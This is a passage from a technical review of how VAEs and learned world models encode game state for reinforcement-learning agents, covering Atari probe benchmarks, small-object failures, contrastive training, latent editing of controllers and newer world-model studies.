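| 8 by 8 sprite, white on black | 96 | 9,600 | 6.9 |

The white ball is worth encoding when the noise is below about 0.93 with β = 1, or below 0.47 with β = 4. The inequality has no term for reward, so a ball that decides every game has the same threshold as a decoration of the same size and contrast.

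The result that Lucas and colleagues proved for linear VAEs sets a stricter limit on the noise variance. A linear decoder needs a separate direction in pixel space for nearly every place the ball can be, and the variance of the images along each direction is only about 12/1,000, or 0.012. All of these directions collapse if the noise variance is above 0.012, and even s = 0.1, which gives a variance of 0.01, is only just low enough to prevent this. A nonlinear encoder can fit every position into two dimensions, but it has to learn to do so during training. Lucas and colleagues also show that, in the linear case, a fixed noise variance that is too high can make the collapsed solution stable, so that no small change to the weights improves the objective.

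DreamerV2, the agent Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues introduced in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), may have run into this problem. It learns a model of a game, which they describe as a sequential VAE, and practises inside it. DreamerV2 matched or beat four rival agents on most of 55 Atari games, but not on Video Pinball. They suggest that the reconstruction loss did little to make the model represent the ball, which occupies a single pixel. The inequality supports this explanation. They used a pixel noise of 1 and a β of 0.1 on grey frames of 64 by 64 pixels, so reconstructing a ball at full contrast lowers the loss by 0.5 nats, while encoding its position adds 0.1 × ln 4,096, or 0.83.

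That estimate is only rough, because DreamerV2's KL term measures how far the latent state departs from a prediction based on earlier frames. Once the model can predict the ball's path, encoding the ball adds much less to the KL term, so the estimate applies mainly to early training. Hafner and colleagues offer their explanation as a hypothesis. They also report strong evidence in favour of reconstruction, since scores fell in 51 of the 55 games when they stopped the image loss from shaping the latent states.

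### The Atari memory benchmark

Anand and colleagues built their benchmark to measure what an encoder captures in practice. It covers 308 variables across 22 games, including the 35 Breakout variables described earlier. Of the 308 variables, 27 give the position of a small object such as a ball or a missile.

They trained each encoder on frames from an agent that acted at random, then froze its weights. Every method used the same convolutional network, which turned a full-size grey screen into 256 numbers. For each variable they trained a linear probe on 35,000 labelled frames and tested it on 10,000 more, with no frame in both sets. The probe has to pick the variable's exact value from the 256 that a byte can hold. They left out variables that hardly changed, because a probe could score well on those by always giving the same answer. They report the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines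 the share of a probe's answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

Three comparisons help to interpret the scores: a classifier that ignores the image and always guesses the most common value, the same convolutional network left untrained with random weights, and a network trained on the labels themselves, which gives an approximate ceiling. The table also includes ST-DIM, the method that Anand and colleagues propose, which the next part explains.

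| Game | Most common value | Untrained network | VAE | ST-DIM | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Pong | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Freeway | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Video Pinball | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Mean of 22 games | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

The untrained network scored higher than the VAE on average, although the VAE beat it in 11 games, lost in 9 and tied in 2. Random filters discard little of a simple image, and a linear probe can recover much of what remains. The VAE's 0.57 on Breakout is therefore weak evidence that training taught it anything about the game, since the untrained network scored 0.51. On Freeway, in which the player crosses lanes of traffic, the VAE did no better than the classifier that ignores the image. Complete posterior collapse would produce this result,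 but so could other failures.

The Breakout score is also an equally weighted average over four categories of variable. The ball is one category and the bricks fall into another, so a vector that encodes nothing about the ball could still score up to 0.75. The scores by category, averaged over all the games, measure more directly how well the vectors encode small objects.

| Category | Untrained network | VAE | Next-frame predictor | ST-DIM | Supervised |
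|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small objects | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| The agent's own position | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Other objects | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Score, clock, lives, display | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Miscellaneous | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

On small objects the VAE scored 0.18, compared with 0.14 for always guessing the most common value. This fits the calculation and Anand and colleagues' explanation that a model of every pixel is penalized little for missing the few in a small object. But small objects were hardest for every method, including the supervised network. The VAE also scored below the untrained network on larger objects and on the score display, so size cannot be its only problem.

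The next-frame predictor beat the VAE in every category. It has the same encoder and also learns from pixel error, but it has no KL term and reconstructs the next frame instead of the current one. The KL penalty probably explains part of the difference in scores, and the change of target may explain the rest. Anand and colleagues' list of settings omits the VAE's pixel noise level. Since that level can determine whether the VAE encodes a ball, a VAE with a lower noise level might have scored considerably higher.

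Veličković, Bošnjak and colleagues (2021), in *Reasoning-Modulated Representations*, object that an agent acting at random may never reach important parts of a game. In Breakout, for example, a random player loses the ball quickly, so its recordings contain mostly intact walls. They therefore collected Atari data with the 32 policies of a trained agent, to imitate players of varying skill. Anand and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection by repeating their tests on frames from a trained agent. On these frames, the VAE and the untrained network both averaged 0.38, and ST-DIM still led with 0.62. On Breakout, however, the VAE improved to 0.59 while the untrained network fell to 0.34, so training the VAE did help in that game.

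These results come from 2019 networks, but researchers have kept using the benchmark. *State Representation Learning Using an Unbalanced Atlas* (2023) and *Maximum Manifold Capacity Representations in State Representation Learning* (2024) both test newer methods on 19 of the games, again with frames from random play. Their methods build on ST-DIM, and the 2024 paper includes ST-DIM and the VAE among the older methods in its comparison.

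### How contrastive training differs

ST-DIM has no decoder and never reconstructs a frame. It trains the encoder on a matching task. Given the features of one frame, the program must pick out the frame that came next from a batch of candidates. For a frame x, a true successor y and a set of candidates y′ that includes y, the loss is

−ln( exp f(x, y) / Σ exp f(x, y′) )

where f is a learned score for how well two sets of features go together. With 64 candidates that all score the same, the loss is ln 64, or 4.16. If the true successor scores 8 and the others 0, it falls to 0.02.

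ST-DIM repeats this task for every patch of the image, which is important for small objects. One version matches the whole frame's features with each patch of the next frame, and another matches each patch with the same patch one step later. Each patch's features depend on about a sixteenth of the screen, and every patch has equal weight in the loss. If the ball is the only thing that changes in a patch, the encoder has to represent it to find the right match, and failing to do so raises the loss by about the same amount whether the ball covers four pixels or forty. When Anand and colleagues matched only whole frames, the score on small objects fell from 0.51 to 0.37.

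Contrastive training can also miss parts of the game state. Boxing shows a clock on the screen, and a network can match frames by the clock alone, without encoding the boxers. Contrastive Predictive Coding, an older contrastive method, scored 0.79 on the clock but only 0.04 on each boxer's vertical position. The VAE scored 0.03 on the clock and between 0.16 and 0.33 on the boxers' positions, which is still low. ST-DIM scored 0.92 on the clock and between 0.37 and 0.56 on the positions. Anand and colleagues conclude that pixel-based methods tend to capture large objects, whereas contrastive methods tend to capture whatever best distinguishes frames, regardless of its size.

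ST-DIM scores higher, but its features are harder to interpret. It has no decoder, so latent traversal isn't possible. Its objective encourages features from which a linear formula can predict the next frame's features, but it doesn't encourage the model to represent each factor in a separate dimension.

Later work has tried the idea inside agents with mixed results. *Contrastive World Models* (Li, 2026) replaces the image decoder in Dreamer, the predecessor of DreamerV2, with a patch-matching loss similar to ST-DIM's. The two versions ended with similar performance on three simulated control tasks with plain backgrounds. With natural video in the background, the contrastive version did much better, because the video dominated the reconstruction loss. The experiment is small, with three random seeds, and Li notes that an earlier contrastive version of Dreamer did worse than reconstruction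 on most tasks.

### Small objects in newer models

Two studies from 2026 test whether more powerful models trained on pixels encode the ball. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probes two such models on Breakout and Pong, using the memory labels from the 2019 benchmark. The first, IRIS, compresses each frame with a VQ-VAE, a relative of the VAE that replaces Gaussian distributions with codes from a fixed list. It represents a 64 by 64 pixel frame with 16 codes from a list of 512, and a second network predicts the next codes. The 16 codes can carry at most 100 nats, so encoding one object leaves less room for the others, whereas a VAE encodes an object only if that reduces the reconstruction error by more than it raises the KL penalty. The second model, DIAMOND, generates frames by gradually removing noise from a random image.

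The probes here predict a number instead of choosing among 256 values, and they are scored by R², the share of the variance they explain. An R² of 1 is perfect, 0 matches always guessing the average, and a negative value is worse. The table gives each network's best linear probe result on Breakout from any of its layers.

| Probe input | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
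| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Both models represent the ball much better than the 2019 results suggested they would, and in IRIS the compression step alone reached an R² of 0.83 for its horizontal position. But the ball is still the weak point. An R² of 0.58 for its height means the typical error is about 65 per cent as large as that of always guessing the average height. In Pong, which has no wall of bricks, the R² for the ball was at least 0.95 in both models. The near-perfect result for the paddle is weak evidence that training helped, because a probe on raw pixels does just as well.

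Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, examined five agents that learn by practising inside a learned model of the game. They froze each model and had it generate play while a separately trained policy chose the actions. In the model belonging to DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2, the ball vanished during play. They suspected that the ball gave the models too little training signal, and added an extra loss on the pixels it covers:

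Σ m (x − x̂)² / max(1, Σ m)

Here m is 1 for ball pixels and 0 elsewhere. Dividing by the number of ball pixels makes the loss an average, so a small ball counts as much as a large one. This removes the size term from the inequality above. A person had to decide that the ball mattered, and a segmentation program found it in each frame.

Lu and colleagues then trained new policies entirely on images from the frozen models and tested them in the real game, where scores range from −21 to 21. The extra loss raised the average score by 5.8 to 12 points for four of the five models. Policies trained on the fifth still averaged −21, apparently because that model responded poorly to the player's actions. The gains are probably somewhat inflated, since the researchers used the same test to choose the weight of the extra loss, and results varied a lot between training runs. Still, this is good evidence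 that the reconstruction loss gives the ball too little weight, because the paired models differed only in their loss. Every policy remained far from a perfect score, so the ball's size explains only part of the failure.

Similar failures occur outside Atari. *Representing Positional Information in Generative World Models for Object Manipulation* (2024) reports that agents in the Dreamer family struggle to represent a target less than five pixels across, and that raising the target's weight in the loss lets the agent learn the task. *IntPhys 2* (2025) reports that the video model Cosmos loses a ball in its reconstructions while the ball is still visible in the original frames, and offers the ball's size as a speculative explanation. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) tested VideoMAE, a network that learns by filling in missing parts of videos, on balls that go out of sight. A test for a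 hidden ball 32 pixels wide gave 1.00, 0.93 and 0.13 at successive time steps and then zero. For a 16-pixel ball it gave 0.40, 0.13 and zero, and for smaller balls it gave zero throughout. Remembering a hidden ball is harder than encoding a visible one, so this result only indirectly supports the calculation.

### What a linear probe leaves open

A high probe score shows that the encoder's output contains a fact, but not that the policy uses it. The score depends only on the encoder, the frames and the labels, so replacing the agent's policy while keeping the same frames would not change it.

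A low score doesn't show that a fact is absent from the features, either. Anand and colleagues also probed the internal features of agents trained on reward with the PPO algorithm. Averaged over the 22 games, these features scored 0.27, compared with 0.38 for an untrained network on the same frames. On Breakout they scored 0.23, yet the agent averaged 580 points, which it could hardly do without some information about the ball. One likely reason for the low score is that the probe has to predict an exact position, while the agent may need to know only whether the ball is to the left or right of the paddle. Anand and colleagues call these results preliminary.

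Results also depend on the type of probe. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position had an R² of −0.27, but a small neural network trained on the same activations reached 0.91. The linear probe alone would have suggested that the layer no longer encoded the position. A more flexible probe is harder to interpret, though, because it may compute part of the answer itself.

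A probe can also score well on one variable by reading another that is correlated with it. With the correlation of 0.9 between paddle and ball from the earlier examples, a probe that reads only the paddle would explain 0.9², or 81 per cent, of the variance in the ball's horizontal position, but it would not predict the ball's height. The gap between horizontal and vertical scores in Zhang's results for Breakout fits this pattern. However, one of the controls counts against this explanation, because the probe on raw pixels could read the paddle almost perfectly and still failed on the ball. A direct test would score the probe separately on frames in which the paddle is far from the ball.

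Probe scores are also only loosely related to performance. *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared several encoders on the four games that its own tests shared with the Atari benchmark. The rank correlation between an encoder's memory-probe score and how well an agent learned with it was 0.527, just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.058). For a probe that predicted reward, the correlation was 0.782. The difference is uncertain with so few games, but it makes sense that a reward probe would better indicate an encoder's usefulness to the agent. In a simple navigation task in *LeWorldModel* (2026), the paper's model matched or beat a rival on every probe but planned worse, which the researchers attribute to the dynamics model or the planning procedure.

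To test whether a model uses a variable that a probe has found, a researcher has to change the representation and see what else changes. Zhang did this in IRIS by shifting its internal values along the direction the probe had found for each variable. Larger shifts changed the predicted codes more, with a correlation of 0.97 for both the ball and the paddle, which Zhang takes as evidence that the model uses these directions. But a larger shift in almost any direction would probably disturb the predictions more, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. Shifting the paddle had about 16 times the effect of shifting the ball. Zhang reads this as heavier reliance on the paddle, but the paddle also covers more of the screen, so moving it would change more of the codes. The test measured only the predicted images, so it doesn't show whether the same shifts would make an agent move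 the paddle differently.

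## Experiments with agents that act on the latent vector

With an input VAE, researchers can test whether an edit to the latent vector changes the agent's actions, which Zhang did not do when editing IRIS. Ha and Schmidhuber's racing agent is the simplest case because its policy is a single linear layer.

### A linear controller for a racing car

The game, CarRacing, shows a car from above on a track that changes with every attempt. The agent controls steering, acceleration and braking, and earns reward for covering as many road tiles as it can in the least time. An agent solves the game if it averages 900 points over 100 consecutive attempts.

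The controller receives the latent vector and the state, or running summary, of the second network, the predictor. The VAE and the predictor learned without reward, while the controller learned from reward through an evolutionary search. Each generation tested 64 controllers on 16 drives each, and the search drew new candidates from near the best. After 1,800 generations, a controller averaged just over 900 points across 1,024 attempts. The search was manageable because the controller has only 867 parameters, compared with 4.3 million in the VAE and 422,000 in the predictor.

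| What the controller received | Adjustable numbers in the controller | Average score over 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Latent vector | 99 | 632 ± 251 |
| Latent vector, passed through a hidden layer of 40 units | 1,443 | 788 ± 141 |
| Latent vector and the predictor's state | 867 | 906 ± 21 |

A controller with no input would give the same three outputs at every step, and no fixed setting could follow a track that changes each time. The score of 632 is therefore good evidence that the latent vector carries information about where the road goes. The car still wobbled and missed the sharper corners, but part of the shortfall came from the controller. Adding a hidden layer raised the score by 156 points with the same 32 numbers as input, as the second row of the table shows. A poor score is therefore weak evidence that the VAE has dropped a feature the driver needs.

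When the agent also received the predictor's state, it drove stably and solved the game. Ha and Schmidhuber attribute the improvement to the predictor's training, which gives its state information about what is likely to come next.

### Reading the steering weights

The controller computes the steering as

steering = tanh( Σ wᵢ zᵢ + Σ vⱼ hⱼ + b )

where z is the latent vector of 32 numbers, h is the predictor's state of 256 numbers, and w, v and b are the controller's weights. The function tanh squeezes the total into the range from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right). Acceleration and braking have formulas of the same form, which gives 3 × (32 + 256) + 3 = 867 weights.

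With a linear controller, raising dimension 4 of the latent vector by one unit adds its weight, w₄, to the steering sum, whatever the frame shows. A researcher can therefore list the 32 steering weights and see which dimensions turn the wheel and in which direction. In a network with hidden layers, the effect of the same change would depend on the other inputs, so no single number could describe it.

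A dimension with a large weight doesn't necessarily have a large effect on the steering, because some dimensions vary much more than others. If dimension 4 has a weight of 0.4 and varies by 1 between frames, it typically moves the total by 0.4. If dimension 9 has a weight of 2 but varies by only 0.05, it moves the total by 0.1. The effect on the steering also depends on the current total. Adding 0.4 to a total of 0 moves the steering from 0 to 0.38, but adding it to a total of 2 moves the steering from 0.96 to 0.98.

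The latent vector need not be disentangled for any of this to work. If R is a rotation of the latent space, then

W z = (W Rᵀ)(R z)

so a controller with weights W Rᵀ that receives the rotated vector acts exactly like the original one. Its score is the same, to the last point. Good control by a linear policy is therefore no evidence that each dimension carries one factor.

The paddle and ball example from the theory section shows how this affects an explanation. Suppose a controller moves the paddle in proportion to b − p, the ball's position minus the paddle's. If each object has its own latent dimension, the controller's weights are 1 on b and −1 on p. If the VAE found the rotated variables a and c instead, b − p equals 1.41 c, so the weights are 0 on a and 1.41 on c. The second controller is arguably easier to explain ("it follows the gap between ball and paddle"), though its latent vector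 would score badly on every test for separate factors.

The weights on the predictor's state are harder to interpret because the VAE's decoder can't turn that state into images. The state supplies 256 of the 288 inputs to each formula. The version with 99 parameters uses only inputs that can be decoded, but it drives worst.

### Testing a dimension by editing it

The online version of Ha and Schmidhuber's paper has sliders that change the latent vector and show the decoded frame. This latent traversal tests the decoder, not the controller. Ha and Schmidhuber don't report how the same changes affect the steering, but that follows directly from the controller's formula.

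Suppose a traversal suggests that dimension 4 encodes how sharply the road ahead bends to the right. The researcher encodes a recorded frame, replaces dimension 4 with its value from another recorded frame, and compares the steering before and after. This keeps the value within the range the controller was trained on. As a control, which Zhang's test lacked, the researcher also makes equally large changes in random directions.

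In this agent, w₄ already gives the immediate effect of the edit, so the researcher learns more by measuring its effect over a whole drive. If holding dimension 4 at its average for 100 attempts lowers the score from 906 to 500, the driving depends on that dimension. If the score barely changes, the controller may be getting the same information elsewhere, most likely from the predictor's state, which depends on earlier latent vectors. The researcher should therefore send the edited vector to the predictor as well as the controller. Otherwise, the predictor's state will still contain information from the unedited vectors.

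These edits show that the steering depends on dimension 4, but they can't confirm that "bend to the right" is the correct label for it. To test the label, the researcher would bend the track in the game while keeping the car in place, and check that the encoder's value for dimension 4 changes while the others stay nearly the same. Together, the two tests connect the bend in the track to the agent's steering.

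The same procedure works for a policy with hidden layers, but the result of a single edit may not hold for other frames. The researcher has to repeat the edit on many frames and report how its effect varies.

### Wall bricks, road tiles and a learned game

Ha and Schmidhuber point out that a VAE trained separately from the task can capture irrelevant details and miss relevant ones. In a shooting game, their VAE reproduced the brick patterns on the side walls, which don't matter to the player. In CarRacing, it failed to reproduce the road tiles, which the agent earns reward for covering.

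The agent still solved the game, probably because the shape of the road is enough to drive along it. Someone who looked only at the score could easily assume that the agent perceives the tiles. *World Models* suggests training the VAE together with a model that also predicts reward, which should help the VAE encode details that matter for the task, but the VAE may then need retraining for a different task.

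In the shooting game, the agent has to dodge fireballs, and its score is the number of time steps it survives. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside the game that the predictor generated, then tested it in the real game. A setting called temperature controls how random the generated game is.

| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
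| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A random policy survives 210 steps in the real game, so the controllers with the best scores in the learned game did no better than random play in the real one. At the lowest temperature, the monsters in the learned game never fired. In early experiments, the controller also found a way of moving that kept the learned monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller had access to the predictor's whole state, which is like giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

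A large controller weight on some part of the predictor's state might reflect a flaw in the learned game, and the corresponding feature might not exist in the real one. However, the controller trained at a temperature of 1.15 did well in the real game even though the VAE often got the number of monsters wrong.

Policies trained in a learned model can still fail in the real environment. *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) describes agents trained in a learned model of a battle game with ten characters. A policy trained only inside the model won no real games. As its results collapsed, reward, deaths and other measures inside the model correlated only weakly with real wins (0.37 at most, ignoring sign), while kills and deaths in the real game had correlations of 0.84 and 0.82. Feeding real play back into the model repaired it in the situations the policy reached. A researcher who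 explains an agent by its behaviour inside the model could miss such a failure.

### DARLA and the pink room

If each factor has its own dimension, a policy can ignore the factors that don't matter and should keep working when those factors change. Higgins, Pal and colleagues (2017) tested this idea in *DARLA* with a beta-VAE. They trained the VAE, froze its encoder, trained a policy on the latent vector, and tested the policy in altered surroundings without further training.

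One task took place in DeepMind Lab, a 3D game environment. The agent earned a point for each can or balloon it picked up and lost a point for each hat or cake. The rooms were pink or green. Cans and hats appeared only in green rooms during policy training, but in a pink room during the test. If a latent dimension encodes "can in a green room", a can in a pink room is new to the policy. If the room and the object have separate dimensions, the policy can learn to rely on the object alone.

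The ordinary beta-VAE failed at the first stage. With β high enough to separate the factors, the objects disappeared from the reconstructions. Higgins and colleagues therefore stopped comparing pixels. They trained a second network, a denoising autoencoder (which learns to restore corrupted images), and compared its internal features for the original image and the reconstruction:

loss = ‖J(x̂) − J(x)‖² + β KL

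J is the part of the second network that turns an image into features. Comparing images by these features gives a learned perceptual loss, because training determines which differences between images count. With this loss, the objects reappeared in the reconstructions, and latent traversals showed separate dimensions for the room's colour scheme and geometry and for the object's type, size and rotation. The objective is no longer a bound on the probability of the images, so β loses its original meaning and only balances the two terms.

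In a second task, a robot arm had to reach for an object, and the ordinary pixel loss was good enough. Higgins and colleagues tested the policy with new camera positions and object colours in simulation, and then on a real arm.

DARLA transferred significantly better than agents that had the same design but used an entangled beta-VAE or the denoising autoencoder as their input. In most cases it beat the next best agent by a significant margin. The paper gives the median gain over the baselines as a 270.3 per cent improvement in one place and as 2.7 times in another, which are not the same quantity. Across agents trained with different values of β, the disentanglement score had a correlation of 0.6 with reward in the pink room, so it accounts for about 36 per cent of the variance in that reward.

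The evidence is confounded because the entangled VAE used a lower β and therefore kept more information. It used all 32 latent dimensions, whereas DARLA's VAE used 20 in the game and 8 for the robot arm. Some of the gain could come from discarding details that a policy might otherwise rely on, whether or not the remaining dimensions were disentangled. Changing the room dimension would help to distinguish these explanations, because a policy that relies only on the object should still take the same actions.

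Higgins and colleagues also controlled the VAE's training data. In the game, the frames showed every object in every room. For the robot, the arm reached for invisible objects at random positions, so that the positions of the arm and the visible object were independent. No one labelled the frames, but someone who knew the factors arranged the data so that they varied independently. In recordings of skilled Breakout play, the factors do not vary independently.

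Updating the encoder during policy training made transfer significantly worse on every task for agents that used A3C, which learns from current play. The updated encoder did very well with DQN, which learns from stored play. Higgins and colleagues do not explain the difference.

### Latent noise and the deterministic autoencoder

Freezing the encoder protects its features but can limit the agent's performance on the original task. Yarats, Zhang and colleagues (2019) studied this on six simulated control tasks in *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images*. They started with an agent that has two networks, a critic that estimates future reward and an actor that chooses actions. This agent did far worse when it learned from images than when it learned from the simulator's true state. On a walking task it scored 33 points from images and 974 from the state,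 and on a running task it scored 366 and 836.

In the first experiment, a beta-VAE was trained on frames from random play, and its latent vector served as the agent's input. The agent did better the more often the VAE was updated on newer frames, but it still fell short of the agent that received the true state. In the next experiment, the agent's own learning signal also adjusted the encoder. Training became unstable, and the agent did worse than when that signal did not reach the encoder.

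Yarats and colleagues traced this to two causes. One is the noise in the latent vector. If the encoder's standard deviation for a dimension is 0.5 and the policy multiplies that dimension by 2, the policy's output for the same frame varies with a standard deviation of 1. Lowering β, which reduces the noise, made training more stable and raised the reward. The other cause is that the actor and critic share an encoder, so the critic's estimates shift each time the actor updates it. Preventing the actor from updating the encoder improved results considerably.

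Their remedy is an autoencoder with no sampling. It minimises

reconstruction error + λ₁ ‖z‖² + λ₂ ‖θ‖²

where θ stands for the decoder's weights and the two constants are tiny (10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷). The critic can adjust the encoder, but the actor can't. The resulting agent matched the best methods of the time that learn a model of the environment. When the researchers added coloured balls bouncing around in the background, it did much better than those methods.

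Reconstructing pixels was still useful, since the VAE's noise had caused the harm. After an agent was trained with reconstruction on the running task, a linear map could recover the body's 8 position values and 9 velocities from its latent vector. This was much harder for an agent trained without reconstruction. The velocities were available because the input was a stack of three frames. Yarats and colleagues also tried reconstructing the true state instead of the image. This worked less well than reconstructing pixels and helped less than they expected, and it was harmful in a task where the agent catches a ball in a cup. They suspect that so few numbers provide too weak an error signal to train a large image encoder.

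This remedy makes individual latent dimensions less likely to be interpretable. Rolínek and colleagues showed that a VAE favors particular latent axes because of its sampling noise and diagonal posterior covariance. The new penalty depends only on the length of the latent vector, which a rotation leaves unchanged, so it does not push the network to encode a leg's position in one dimension and its speed in another. The features that made control easier are easy to recover with labels and a linear map, but there is less reason to expect latent traversals to show them separately.

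### Latent dimensions as candidate causes

Editing the latent vector shows which dimensions an existing policy uses, and a related method trains a policy to use only the right ones. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), by de Haan and others, studies policies that learn by copying an expert's recorded actions. Such a policy can rely on nuisance variables instead of the ones that led the expert to act, according to the survey *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning* (2024).

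Suppose a corner of each Breakout frame showed the expert's previous action. The expert often repeats an action for several frames, so a policy that copies the displayed action would match most of the recorded actions. When playing on its own, the policy would repeat its own previous action and ignore the ball. Its accuracy on the recordings would not reveal this problem, because the display and the ball both predict the expert's next action.

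The method needs a list of variables that might be causes, and pixels are poor candidates. De Haan and others therefore trained a beta-VAE on a mixture of expert and random play, so that it would also cover situations the expert avoids. They used the encoder's mean for each latent dimension as a candidate cause, which avoids the sampling noise that caused problems for Yarats and colleagues.

Recordings alone aren't enough to determine which candidate features matter, so the policy has to be tested in the game. In the Breakout example, a policy that depends on the display would lose quickly and one that depends on the ball would not, so a few games are enough to tell them apart. On the Atari games in the study, such trials brought the reward close to that of a policy trained on frames without the misleading information. Dropout, a simpler remedy that randomly hides inputs during training,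 beat the confused policy in only one game, UpNDown. The survey also describes a way to mask nuisance dimensions using a statistical test, without further queries to the expert or the game.

The approach depends heavily on disentanglement. If one dimension mixed the ball's position with the display, removing it would remove both, and no choice of dimensions would give the right policy. Good reward after the trials therefore suggests that the dimensions separated the misleading information well enough to leave it out. This is stronger evidence about the latent vector than an ordinary score, though it applies only to the separation of useful from misleading variables. The number of possible subsets also grows quickly, from 1,024 for ten dimensions to about 4.3 billion for the racing agent's 32.

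### Newer world models, with and without pixels

Dreamer agents combine Ha and Schmidhuber's VAE and predictor into one model, so the latent state is trained both to reproduce the frame and to be predictable. According to *DreamTest* (2026), the model has a recurrent state and a random latent state, and it computes the latent state in two ways. The posterior uses the current observation, while the prior predicts the latent state without it. Only the prior is available when the agent practises in imagination.

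The KL term penalizes only information that the prior failed to predict, which changes what a latent dimension means. The position of a Breakout ball in steady flight may therefore be encoded mostly in the recurrent state, while the random latent state encodes unpredicted events, such as a change of direction. A researcher who looked for the ball in the random state alone might wrongly conclude that the agent doesn't represent its position.

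Researchers still disagree about whether such agents should reconstruct pixels. The DreamerV2 experiments favour reconstruction, since scores fell in most games once the image loss stopped shaping the latent states. DIAMOND, the diffusion model that Zhang probed, goes further and generates the frames themselves. Its paper is subtitled "Visual Details Matter in Atari". DIAMOND has no short list of latent numbers to traverse, so Zhang had to look for the ball in the network's internal layers.

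Other models predict the latent vector of the next frame instead of reconstructing the image. They need some other signal to keep the encoder from collapsing to a constant vector, which is trivial to predict. V-JEPA 2, a large video model, and LeWorldModel (LeWM) work this way. TD-MPC2 does too, but also learns from reward. Like ST-DIM, these models have no decoder for latent traversals, so researchers usually inspect their features with probes, which need labels.

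### High scores from inaccurate models

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested whether agents that control well have also learned how their environment works. They compared DreamerV3, which rebuilds pixels, with TD-MPC2 and LeWM, which don't. They call a model faithful if different states have different latent vectors and if

f̂( r(s), a ) = r( f(s, a) )

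Here s is the true state, a is an action, f gives the environment's next state, r maps a state to its latent vector, and f̂ is the model's prediction of the next latent vector. Predicting from the current latent vector and the action should give the same result as taking the action in the environment and encoding the next state.

The measure, latent rollout consistency, starts the model at one moment, gives it a recorded sequence of actions, and compares its predicted latent vector with the one it infers from the real frames. A perfect model scores 100 per cent at every prediction distance. The experiments used three simple simulated tasks, with each model trained four times on images and four times on the true state. The table shows results for CartPole, in which a cart must swing a pole upright and balance it. The velocity error is a percentage of the error of a probe trained on shuffled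 labels.

| Model | Consistency after 10 steps, from state | Consistency after 10 steps, from images | Velocity error, from state | Velocity error, from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2 | 63.8 | 2.3 | 9.5 |
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4 | 29.6 | 1.2 | 11.5 |
| LeWM | 100.0 | 96.7 | 0.7 | 10.2 |

Averaged over the tasks, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 earned high rewards from images despite poor predictions. LeWM had the most consistent predictions from images on CartPole, but its reward there was only 151, compared with 757 when it received the true state. LeWM chooses actions by planning with its model, and ten accurate steps are far too few to plan a swing. In these tests, reward and short-range accuracy were poor predictors of each other.

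Across the three tasks, a nonlinear probe read positions from the latent vectors with errors of 0 to 7 per cent in most conditions, and velocities with errors of 3 to 22 per cent. Adding the true velocities to the image features greatly improved the predictions of TD-MPC2 and LeWM but didn't help DreamerV3. In a separate experiment, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave LeWM the true state in coordinates that were scrambled without losing information. LeWM solved the task after one layer of scrambling but failed after two, so having the information in the input was not enough for it to learn usable features.

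They also showed that accurate probes don't guarantee good planning. When they added noise to the steps of a perfect simulator and planned with it, reward fell even though the probes still recovered the state perfectly.

The researchers measured consistency on random actions, but DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learn mostly from situations that their own policies reach, so their models may be more accurate in those situations. The researchers instead suggest that training on reward permits shortcuts, or that the policy and value networks hold predictive information that the explicit model lacks. They present the results as counterexamples from simple, deterministic tasks, and don't claim that every world model fails this way.

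The finding limits how well an agent's decoded predictions can explain its behavior. DreamerV3 can turn its imagined future into a video, which a viewer might take as what the agent expects to happen. But if an agent can still balance the pole when its predictions drift away from the real outcome within ten steps, its success isn't evidence that such a video is reliable.

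## Studies that train a separate VAE to explain an agent

Most trained agents don't contain a VAE, so researchers who want to use one to explain an agent have to train it separately on the agent's recorded frames. Other methods start from the numbers inside the agent's network, and some of their tests would also work for checking a separate VAE.

### A map of the agent's path

Takagi and colleagues used recordings of six agents for each game to chart agents' play for non-experts. Three of the agents estimate future reward, like the agent built by Mnih and colleagues. One learns a policy alongside such estimates, and two come from evolutionary search. The method works for all six because it needs only the recorded frames.

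A beta-VAE first encodes every frame, which turns a game into a path through latent space. The clustering algorithm ST-DBSCAN then groups frames that are close together in both latent space and time. It forms a cluster when enough points lie within a set distance of one point. Because the algorithm also considers time, two visits to the same situation half a minute apart end up in separate clusters. The decoder then turns the median latent vector of each cluster into a picture, and these pictures, joined in chronological order, summarise the game.

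The interface shows the pictures as a map and as a slider. On the map, similar pictures are near each other, and dots move along the lines between them to show the passage of time. The slider shows one agent's pictures from left to right.

Takagi and colleagues chose a beta-VAE to make the dimensions more meaningful, but the map hardly depends on this. It uses distances between latent vectors, which don't change when the latent space is rotated, so mixed dimensions do little harm. However, viewers never see the dimensions individually, so the map can't show that any of them has a meaning.

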